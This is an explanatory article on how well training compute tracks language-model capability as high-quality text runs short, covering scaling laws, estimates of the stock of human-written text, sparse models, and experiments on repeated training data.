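# Training compute as a measure of AI capability when high-quality data runs short, and what that does to forecasts

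## How training compute, data and capability are related

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, and developers set most of their values in pre-training. In this stage the model works through a very large body of text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, and the training software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a model's final training run. It excludes experiments, failed runs and the computation used to answer users later.

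For several years, training compute has served as a proxy for what a model can do, and many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate its growth. This practice relies on regularities that researchers measured while text was plentiful. But high-quality text is finite, and increases in compute used to come with more text. How well compute indicates capability when text runs short depends on what compute and text each contribute.

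### Counting operations and dividing a budget

For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens, training compute is approximately

C = 6ND

The six in 6ND comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included smaller operations that 6ND ignores and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND for six model sizes. By this approximation, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³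 = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A developer with more compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, later trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model and text should grow at the same rate. They attributed the disagreement partly to the training schedule. Training software makes smaller adjustments to a model as a run proceeds, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made runs on less text look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length.

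DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of text. Hoffmann and colleagues later used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

Researchers call this equal growth compute-optimal training because it gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of compute. Since C is proportional to N times D, model size and the amount of text each grow with the square root of compute, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Five times the compute calls for √5, or about 2.2, times as many tokens. The rule considers only the compute used in training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, developers often go far above 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller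 model is cheaper to run. This overtraining uses more text for a given amount of compute.

The growth rate of compute then determines how fast the demand for text grows. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, a statistics page last updated on 5 November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six times. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, and has added up to a factor of about 10,000. At that rate, compute-optimal training needs 2.2 times as much text every year, and a 10,000-fold rise in compute needs a hundredfold rise in text.

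### A worked example with and without new text

The training software scores a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. If the model gave the correct next token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the loss of the model is the average over a large text. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16 percent for the right token. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the following scaling law to their runs:

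L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents α and β set how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. The constants published in 2022 were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

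The model above has 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its size term is 406.4/(10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.074 and its text term is 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 = 0.084, so the loss is 1.848. If the developer gets ten times the compute but no new text, the only use for it that the law covers is a model ten times as large. The developer could also train on the same text again, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs of less than one pass, so it does not cover that case. The larger model's size term is 0.034, which lowers the loss by 0.040. A second tenfold rise in compute reduces the size term to 0.015, and a third reduces it to 0.007. The text term stays at 0.084 throughout.

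If the developer can find new text, the model and the training text each grow by a factor of √10 (about 3.2) at every step, and both terms of the loss shrink. The table shows how much the loss falls at each step, first with the 2022 constants and then with a later set.

| Tenfold rise in compute | Text fixed, 2022 constants | Model and text grow, 2022 constants | Text fixed, 2024 constants | Model and text grow, 2024 constants |
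|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 9 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| From 9 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| From 9 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 0.008 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.015 |

With the 2022 constants, a lack of new text makes very little difference during the first tenfold rise in compute. The third tenfold rise, however, lowers the loss by only about a third as much as it would have with more text. Together, the three rises increase compute a thousandfold, but on fixed text they reach only the loss that a 36-fold rise would have reached with growing text. The limited text also accounts for 0.084 of the loss, which even an infinitely large model could not remove. A developer who does find more text needs 474 trillion tokens by the end, over thirty times the original amount.

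The 2024 constants come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered the results of 240 training runs from a published chart and refitted the same formula, with E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as the 2022 team confirmed. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, in line with the 20 that the 2022 team had used for Chinchilla.

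This changes the example considerably. The text term at the start is now only 0.032, and the starting model, at 150 tokens per parameter, is small for the amount of text it has read. Growing the model alone is therefore the better choice at the first step, and the thousandfold rise in compute on fixed text is worth a 290-fold rise with growing text, instead of a 36-fold one. In both versions the effect has the same direction, and each step brings less than half as much as the one before. The size of the effect is much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues give B a value of 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, and both sets of constants rest on models with at most about 16 billion parameters, far fewer than in the example. The formula itself may also change. *Skaling* (2026) presents an alternative to the 2022 form that predicts the outcomes of most held-out training runs with smaller errors.

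### From loss to capability

A fall of 0.040 in loss raises the typical probability of the right token from about 15.8 to 16.4 percent. But users and forecasters care about whether a model can answer a chemistry question or repair a program, and loss is only loosely related to this. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection on which Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two, yet it did worse on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

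Some abilities can also appear only once training compute is large enough. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) showed that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do hardly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Above that level, accuracy rises by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning on scored tasks, can also give a model new abilities without changing its pre-training loss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute for initial training still improves models.

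Comparing compute with capability requires a measure of capability that does not depend on loss or compute. A single benchmark is a poor measure over long periods because models soon reach the top scores. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, currently 41, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare pupils who took different exams. It puts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. In Epoch AI's example, a model at 140 should score 25 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 72 percent. The calculation uses only benchmark results, with no assumptions about compute or release date.

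Scores on the index are meaningful only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of 2025 at 150. When the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes at a given success rate. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, including the possibility that developers train specifically for them. It also reduces different abilities, such as programming and interpreting images, to one number.

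### Software progress and effective compute

Capability depends on more than the amount of compute and text, because developers also learn to do more with both. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. An improvement's compute multiplier is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. Effective compute is actual training compute times the accumulated multipliers.

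Suppose a certain score used to take a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and better filtering of the training text cuts this to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The filtering has a compute multiplier of 4. A developer who applies it to a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵, measured against the old methods. If a better model design adds a multiplier of 1.5, effective compute rises to 6 × 10²⁵. If the developer also buys five times as much actual compute, it rises to 3 × 10²⁶, thirty times the original, though the developer has paid for only five times as much compute. This calculation assumes that each multiplier is the same for small and large runs, which isn't true of scale-dependent improvements, whose multiplier grows with the size of the run.

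Software progress can make up for a shortage of text as well as a shortage of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) includes this in the scaling law by replacing N and D with an effective model size and an effective amount of data, both of which rise over time even if the actual quantities stay the same. If data efficiency doubles in the worked example, 15 trillion tokens improve the model as much as 30 trillion did before. With the 2022 constants, the text term falls from 0.084 to 0.069. This gain of 0.015 requires no additional compute and is nearly twice the gain from the third tenfold increase in compute on fixed text. With the 2024 constants, the gain is 0.007, slightly less than the gain from that third increase.

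### Three meanings of "good proxy"

People who call training compute a good proxy for capability may mean any of three things. The first is that, among models from the same date, the one trained with more compute is usually better. The second is that compute and capability follow similar trends over the years. The third is that adding compute causes capability to increase when everything else stays the same.

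*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well compute ranks models. It compares the MMLU-Pro benchmark scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After adjusting for release period and developer, it finds that a model scoring 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute. Yet compute explains only 32 percent of the variation between models, or 45 percent among the major developers. Even within one company, after adjusting for release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Compute is therefore a reliable guide to which of two models is better when they differ a thousandfold in compute, but a very weak one when they differ threefold.

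Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, but it would be a mistake to rely too heavily on that figure.

The analysis by Mertens and colleagues depends on outside estimates of compute for the large proprietary models, whose developers do not disclose it. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times that of Grok 4, which at about 5 × 10²⁶ is the largest run in Epoch AI's list of key findings. Compute remained the main factor when they repeated the analysis without these estimates. They also left out reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and have since led the field.

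Methods improved in the same years that compute budgets grew, so a chart of capability against training compute cannot separate their effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, used families of models that share one training recipe and differ only in scale to try to separate them. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, capability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. On the paper's scale, the average slope implies that a fivefold rise in compute adds about 0.27 units. The frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year, so growth in compute at the usual rate of about fivefold a year would explain about half of the advance. That share ranges from a third to three fifths, depending on which family's slope is used.

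Capability has also tracked training compute less closely of late. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning, and the long-run growth rate of compute does not explain the difference. In early 2026 Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

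A shortage of text bears directly on the claim that extra compute produces extra capability. In the worked example, successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss by 0.040, then 0.018, then 0.008. The shortage affects the ranking of models by compute only indirectly. Among models trained on the same fixed text, the one with ten times the compute still has the lower loss, but by a smaller margin, so differences in method between developers can more easily reverse the order. Compute also tracks capability less well over time if developers respond to poor returns by spending their money elsewhere, or if they keep enlarging their training runs and gain less from each. Tracking can also fail for reasons unrelated to text, such as post-training that reaches the same capability with less compute. And it can last for years after extra compute has stopped adding much capability, if software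 progress keeps capability rising alongside compute.

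## The estimate of when human-written text runs out

The worked example assumed that the supply of new text stops at 15 trillion tokens. The best-known estimate of the real limit comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which Epoch AI revised in 2024. The revised version puts the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that language models will be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

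### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so Villalobos and colleagues multiplied averages. They estimated that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which most open training datasets derive, gave them the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes. A token takes up about 4 bytes. This gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

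The published figure of 510 trillion tokens is higher because the team ran a simulation that drew each quantity from a lopsided range. The index, for example, may hold from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages. The 95 percent interval for the total runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens. As a check, the team also estimated the total text internet users have written over the years, which came to 3,100 trillion tokens. This is an upper bound because it includes everything on sites that search engines cannot reach.

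Much of this text is not useful for training. No accepted measure of quality exists, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at how much text other researchers could discard before their models got worse. In one experiment, the best model was trained on a tenth of the original crawl. They concluded that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on.

The last adjustment is for repeated use, because a model still learns something from a second or third pass over the same text. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size. Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at 5, since larger gains would take an impractical number of passes. A typical quality share of 20 percent reduces the 510 trillion raw tokens to about 100 trillion tokens of distinct text, and a repetition factor of about 3 raises the effective stock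 to roughly 300 trillion. The 2024 summary by Villalobos and colleagues gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for this effective stock.

The 2022 version of the paper estimated that there were about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and predicted that models would use them up by 2024. It assumed that good data was an even mix of web text and edited sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text can be better for training than edited collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that repeating data does little harm at first, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The predicted date is now four years later because researchers learned to make better use of the same web text, and similar findings could move it again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the older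 figure of about 10 trillion tokens for high-quality public text, although several developers have since reported training on three times as much.

### When demand reaches the stock

For the demand side, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to two projections. One extends the growth in dataset size across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which was 2.4-fold a year, from a starting point of 10 trillion tokens. The other takes a projection of training compute and converts it into tokens with the compute-optimal rule. If N = D/20, then C = 6ND becomes

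D = √(20C/6)

The two projections stay close together until about 2030, when limits on money, chips and electricity slow the compute-based one. Combined, they reach the full stock of human-written text in 2028 in the median case, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032. The paper puts the stock at that point closer to 400 trillion tokens. By the formula, that corresponds to a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4.

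A simple calculation can check the date. Meta trained Llama 3, released in April 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion. If demand for tokens grows 2.2-fold a year, in step with compute, it reaches 33 trillion in 2025, 73 trillion in 2026, 160 trillion in 2027 and 351 trillion in 2028. It passes 300 trillion after ln 20 / ln 2.2 = 3.8 years, in early 2028.

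Because demand is growing so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock of text shifts the date only a little. Demand would reach 100 trillion after 2.4 years and 1,000 trillion after 5.3 years. The growth rate matters at least as much as the size of the stock. A later Epoch AI page on dataset sizes reports that language model datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would bring the date forward to the summer of 2026.

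Overtraining also brings the date forward. A developer who overtrains by a factor of five uses five times as many tokens per parameter. With the same compute, the model is smaller by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, and trains on 2.2 times as much text. That is about one year's growth in demand, so the median date becomes 2027. Overtraining by a factor of 100 takes ten times as much text and moves the date to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten, but the practice is most common for small models because it wastes too much compute in the largest runs. Villalobos and colleagues considered a factor of five reasonable at the frontier.

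### What "exhausted" means

In this forecast, text runs out when one training run uses the whole effective stock. Later models can still train on the same text, but the dataset stops growing, so each further rise in compute brings less improvement, as in the fixed-text example. In a similar calculation with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that larger models alone could still deliver the equivalent of about two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off.

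The estimate also excludes much data, including text written by models and the 60 to 90 percent of web text that the filters reject. Social media platforms and messaging services each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that even if developers could use all of this private text, it would delay the date by only about a year and a half. They doubted that developers would get it, because using private messages would violate people's privacy and competing companies each control part of the text.

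Estimates for images and video vary more. Villalobos and colleagues counted each image or second of video as 30 tokens and estimated that there are 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, too little to prevent a shortage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates 1,000 trillion to 10,000 trillion tokens of video, but notes that a frame carries less meaning than a paragraph of text.

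IFP's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), an essay from a US think tank, disputes that data is scarce. It compares the largest known training dataset, about 180 terabytes, with the estimated 180 zettabytes that people, companies and governments have digitised, a billion times as much. It argues that the obstacle is access, because owners lose control of data they share. This argument is persuasive for hospital records or company files, but the ratio is misleading because it compares text with digitised data of every kind, including sensor readings. A second of video, for example, takes up far more storage than 30 tokens of text, which need about 120 bytes.

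Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 90 trillion tokens. Their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Why sparse models may reach the limit sooner

The forecast assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. In the usual design, called mixture of experts, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which only 49 billion are active for each token. Because the inactive parameters aren't used in the computation for that token, training compute is approximately six times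 the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

Sparsity changes the best way to divide a compute budget. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes training sparse models at several fixed budgets while varying the share of inactive experts. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best of them had more parameters in total but fewer active ones. With fewer active parameters, the same compute can process more training tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern in a new set of runs.

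Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimates how much text a sparse model would need. From charts by Abnar and colleagues, Nesov read that a model with one in eight experts active needs about three times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, and a model with one in 32 active needs about six times as many. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter to be optimal for its largest Llama 3 model, instead of the usual 20, so Nesov multiplied 40 by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser model. He expected new data centres to make a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP possible in 2026. That run would need √(240C/6) = 400 trillion tokens, where C is its compute in FLOP, compared with 115 trillion for a dense model at 20 tokens per parameter.

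At Nesov's ratio, a run reaches 300 trillion tokens with a twelfth of the compute that a dense model would need. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs reach that size about a year and a half sooner. But the largest runs by Abnar and colleagues used 10²¹ FLOP, so the argument extrapolates their result by a factor of four million. The ratio is also the one that reaches a given loss with the least compute when text is unlimited. A developer short of text can make the model denser and waste some compute. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) supports this choice, because it found that denser models keep their reasoning ability better when data is limited.

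The forecast may also overestimate how much repetition helps sparse models. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, kept the total number of training tokens fixed and filled it by repeating smaller and smaller amounts of distinct text. Small dense models got noticeably worse at about eight repeats, and sparse ones at about four. By 32 repeats, the sparse models had gone from being ahead of the dense ones to being behind. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a model during training, prevented much of the damage, and with enough of it the sparse models stayed ahead even at 64 repeats. The repetition factor of up to five in the 300 trillion estimate comes from dense models, so it may be too high for sparse ones trained without such measures. The problem may be specific to mixture of experts. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data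 Is Scarce*, studied another kind of sparsity, in which individual parameters are set to zero and the pattern changes during training. Repeated text stayed useful for longer in these models than in dense ones.

### Access and spending in 2026

The estimate counts everything in a search index, including text that its owners don't allow AI developers to use, and owners have become less willing to allow it. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) describes publishers adding bans on AI training, and Chinese platforms such as WeChat and Douyin that share no data with outside developers. These barriers matter more in China because only 1.3 percent of web content is in Chinese, compared with nearly half in English. The Chinese government announced in June 2026 that it would build national training datasets by 2028. It is unclear how many of the 300 trillion tokens these barriers have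 closed off. At the growth rate above, losing half of them would make the text run out ten or eleven months sooner.

Developers increasingly pay for data that nobody has published. The AI researcher Will Depue, in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026), estimates that they spend about $7 billion a year on outside data suppliers, in addition to their internal efforts. One supplier, the three-year-old Mercor, reportedly has revenue of $2 billion. Depue argues that AI has entered a "data-limited regime" and calls for data collection on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. He proposes taking a census of what existing datasets lack, then licensing data, buying whole companies for their records, and making agreements with firms to stop deleting files. He thinks better data efficiency would not remove the need for this, because no model can learn a profession's working knowledge if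 nobody has recorded it.

Depue expects spending on data to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, a fourteenfold rise in four years. He argues mainly that data matters as much as compute and should attract comparable budgets. A reader of the essay objected that companies with valuable records have strong reason not to sell them, because doing so would give away their advantage.

Commissioned data also cannot match the web in volume. At the wages Villalobos and colleagues use, $7 billion would buy at most about three trillion tokens a year, and experts cost far more per word than typists. Much of the money also goes to reinforcement learning tasks rather than pre-training text. If this spending proves worthwhile, it will be because the material teaches models things that the web does not contain.

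### The forecast against the record so far

The table compares dataset sizes with the path that starts from Llama 3 and grows 2.2-fold a year. The figures up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's dataset page. The exact figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro comes from The Decoder, and the figure for the last model comes from its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026).

| Model | Release | Training tokens (trillions) | Growth path (trillions) |
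|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 18 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | 33 |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 36 | 33 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 16 | 40 |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | at least 58 |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 94 |

For a year, the largest datasets grew as the forecast assumed, but no later model in the table was trained on more than Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the effective stock. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b but only 23 trillion for a smaller OpenAI model released the same day, so the higher number is probably an estimate calculated from compute. The forecast cannot have failed yet, because its range only starts in 2026. But if the published figures were representative, demand for text would be lower than forecast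 and the median date of 2028 would be too early.

The models with published dataset sizes are probably not representative. By the formula for sparse models, DeepSeek V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute of Grok 4. Developers with compute budgets of this size have no use for 300 trillion tokens, so their datasets are little evidence about whether there is a shortage at the frontier. Epoch AI's page has no figure for any Claude or Gemini model or for GPT-5. NVIDIA describes the training data of DeepSeek V4-Pro only as "More than 10 Trillion Tokens" and its collection as undisclosed. A total like this does not separate new text from repeats, or human writing from model output. Tokens also differ in length, so Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion by other developers' counts.

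IFP argues that secret datasets cannot be ten or a hundred times larger than the known ones, because training on them would take ten or a hundred times the compute. This holds only if the number of active parameters stays the same. If a developer used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Grok 4 took, entirely for pre-training, the run would use 41 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 141 trillion at Nesov's 240. At the ratio DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, nearly 700 tokens per active parameter, it would use about 240 trillion, four fifths of the estimated stock. Outsiders cannot tell which of these cases is closest to the truth without the token counts or the active parameters of the largest models.

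## Experiments that spend more compute on the same text

A developer who runs out of new text can train the model on the same text again, which the 2022 scaling law does not cover. How much new text this replaces depends on the number of passes, the size of the model and how well the training method prevents memorisation.

### The declining worth of a repeated token

Before 2023, developers trained most large language models on a single pass through the text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters to measure the effect of repetition. The longest runs covered 900 billion tokens, and some small models made up to 1,500 passes through the same text. In one comparison, two models with 8.7 billion parameters each trained on 178 billion tokens, one using only distinct tokens and the other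 making four passes through 44 billion distinct tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5 percent higher. Further passes produced smaller gains, and eventually additional compute produced no improvement.

To put this into the scaling law, the team replaced the number of tokens read with an effective amount of text, D′. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of repeats (one less than the number of passes), then

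D′ = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

The fitted constant 15 means that a token loses roughly a fifteenth of its remaining value with each repeat. When R is small, the bracket is close to 1 + R, so repeated text is worth almost as much as new text. As R grows, the bracket approaches 16, so no number of passes can make a dataset worth more than 16 times its size in new text.

For the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, four passes are equivalent to 15 × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2))] = 56 trillion new tokens, close to the 60 trillion that the model reads. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 157 trillion new tokens for 240 trillion tokens read, and forty passes to 223 trillion for 600 trillion. With the 2022 constants, four passes reduce the text term of the loss from 0.084 to 0.058, and 60 trillion new tokens would have reduced it to 0.057.

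Muennighoff and colleagues used a similar formula for models that are too large for their text. They concluded that a developer short of text should put extra compute into both model size and passes over the text, but slightly more into passes. In their formula, loss levels off as passes accumulate, which is an important gap because loss rose again in some of their runs. They expected that suitable regularisation (any technique that discourages a model from memorising) could prevent this.

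### Pre-training with a fixed text and unlimited compute

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested that idea in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go if compute were unlimited.

The experiments began with the usual recipe of more passes and larger models. For a model with 300 million parameters, extra passes at first lowered the loss on unseen text and then raised it. Even with the number of passes tuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because of overfitting. A model with seven parameters for every token of text can memorise much of what it reads, which lowers its loss on that text but doesn't help it predict anything else. The best loss the usual recipe reached on unseen text was 3.75.

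The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a pattern persists only if the text keeps reinforcing it. Developers usually set it to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best value was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, over 30 times the usual, for the two largest. With these settings a larger model was always better, and the loss closely followed the curve

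L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. The team took the limit of this curve, 3.43, as the measure of the recipe. At any fixed budget, a recipe that improves quickly and then stops can look better than one that keeps improving. If compute is unlimited, only the limit matters.

The second remedy was ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Each model starts from different random parameters and reads the text in a different order. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters already gave a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One theoretical explanation is that a single model learns only some of the useful features, and separately trained models learn different ones. Consistent with this, large ensembles worked best when each member was trained with more passes over the text and less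 weight decay than was best for a model used alone. Increasing both the number of models and their size gave an estimated limit of 3.17.

Kim and colleagues converted these losses into data efficiency by calculating how much more text the usual recipe would need to match them.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data efficiency at that loss | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
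| Usual | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17 | 3.75 |

The headline figure of 5.17 comes from extrapolating twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The 3.75 figure is safer because it comes from five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a larger gain on half as much text, with averaged models of 1.8 billion parameters each (18 billion in all) that learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

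The last column of the table can also be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute makes up for a shortage of text. The best single model read the text eight times, which took about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the 6ND formula. If the five averaged models each read it 16 times, following the team's rule for ensembles, they took ten times as much compute. Ten times the compute therefore had the same effect as 3.75/2.09 = 1.8 times as much text. In compute-optimal training, a developer with ten times the compute would use 3.2 times as much text.

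An ensemble also takes more compute to use, because every member has to process every request. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate new text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size. It therefore kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement at an eighth of the size. Distilling even a single 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size produced a better model than the original. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports the view that this is a hidden form of averaging. In that study, averaging several models distilled in this way brought no improvement over averaging ordinary ones.

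The gains carried over to benchmarks. On three sets of simple science and common-sense questions, the best ensemble beat the best model from the usual recipe by over 9 percent on average. The team also continued training Llama 3.2, a finished model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. Eight models averaged together, each trained on 4 billion tokens of this text, scored 40.6 percent on average, while a reference model trained on all 73 billion scored 39.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favors the averaged models because the reference model kept its original training settings, and smaller batches alone had raised the score on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

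### Scaling laws for distinct and repeated text

Several groups have since looked for a law that covers overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept the 2022 law and added a penalty. The simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

D is now the number of tokens read, repeats included, so a repeated token counts in full in the third term. The last term is a separate penalty for repetition, which grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per distinct token. The team trained models of up to a billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and found P = 0.023 at the usual weight decay. For a model with as many parameters as distinct tokens, four repeats would then add 4 × 0.023 ≈ 0.09 to the loss. This law explained 95 percent of the variation among runs with more than one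 pass, compared with 58 percent for the effective-text formula.

The two laws lead to different advice. Under the penalty, repetition is worthwhile at first, but beyond a certain amount of compute a developer should train a larger model for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each law implies for the same budget, in one case 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP:

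| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 law, repeats treated as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective text | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity expresses loss as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. The larger model with fewer passes did better here and in the two other cases Lovelace and colleagues tried. They also found why Muennighoff and colleagues had favoured more passes. The basic constants in Muennighoff's law came from other people's experiments and fitted the team's own single-pass runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the constants, the law favoured a larger model with fewer passes.

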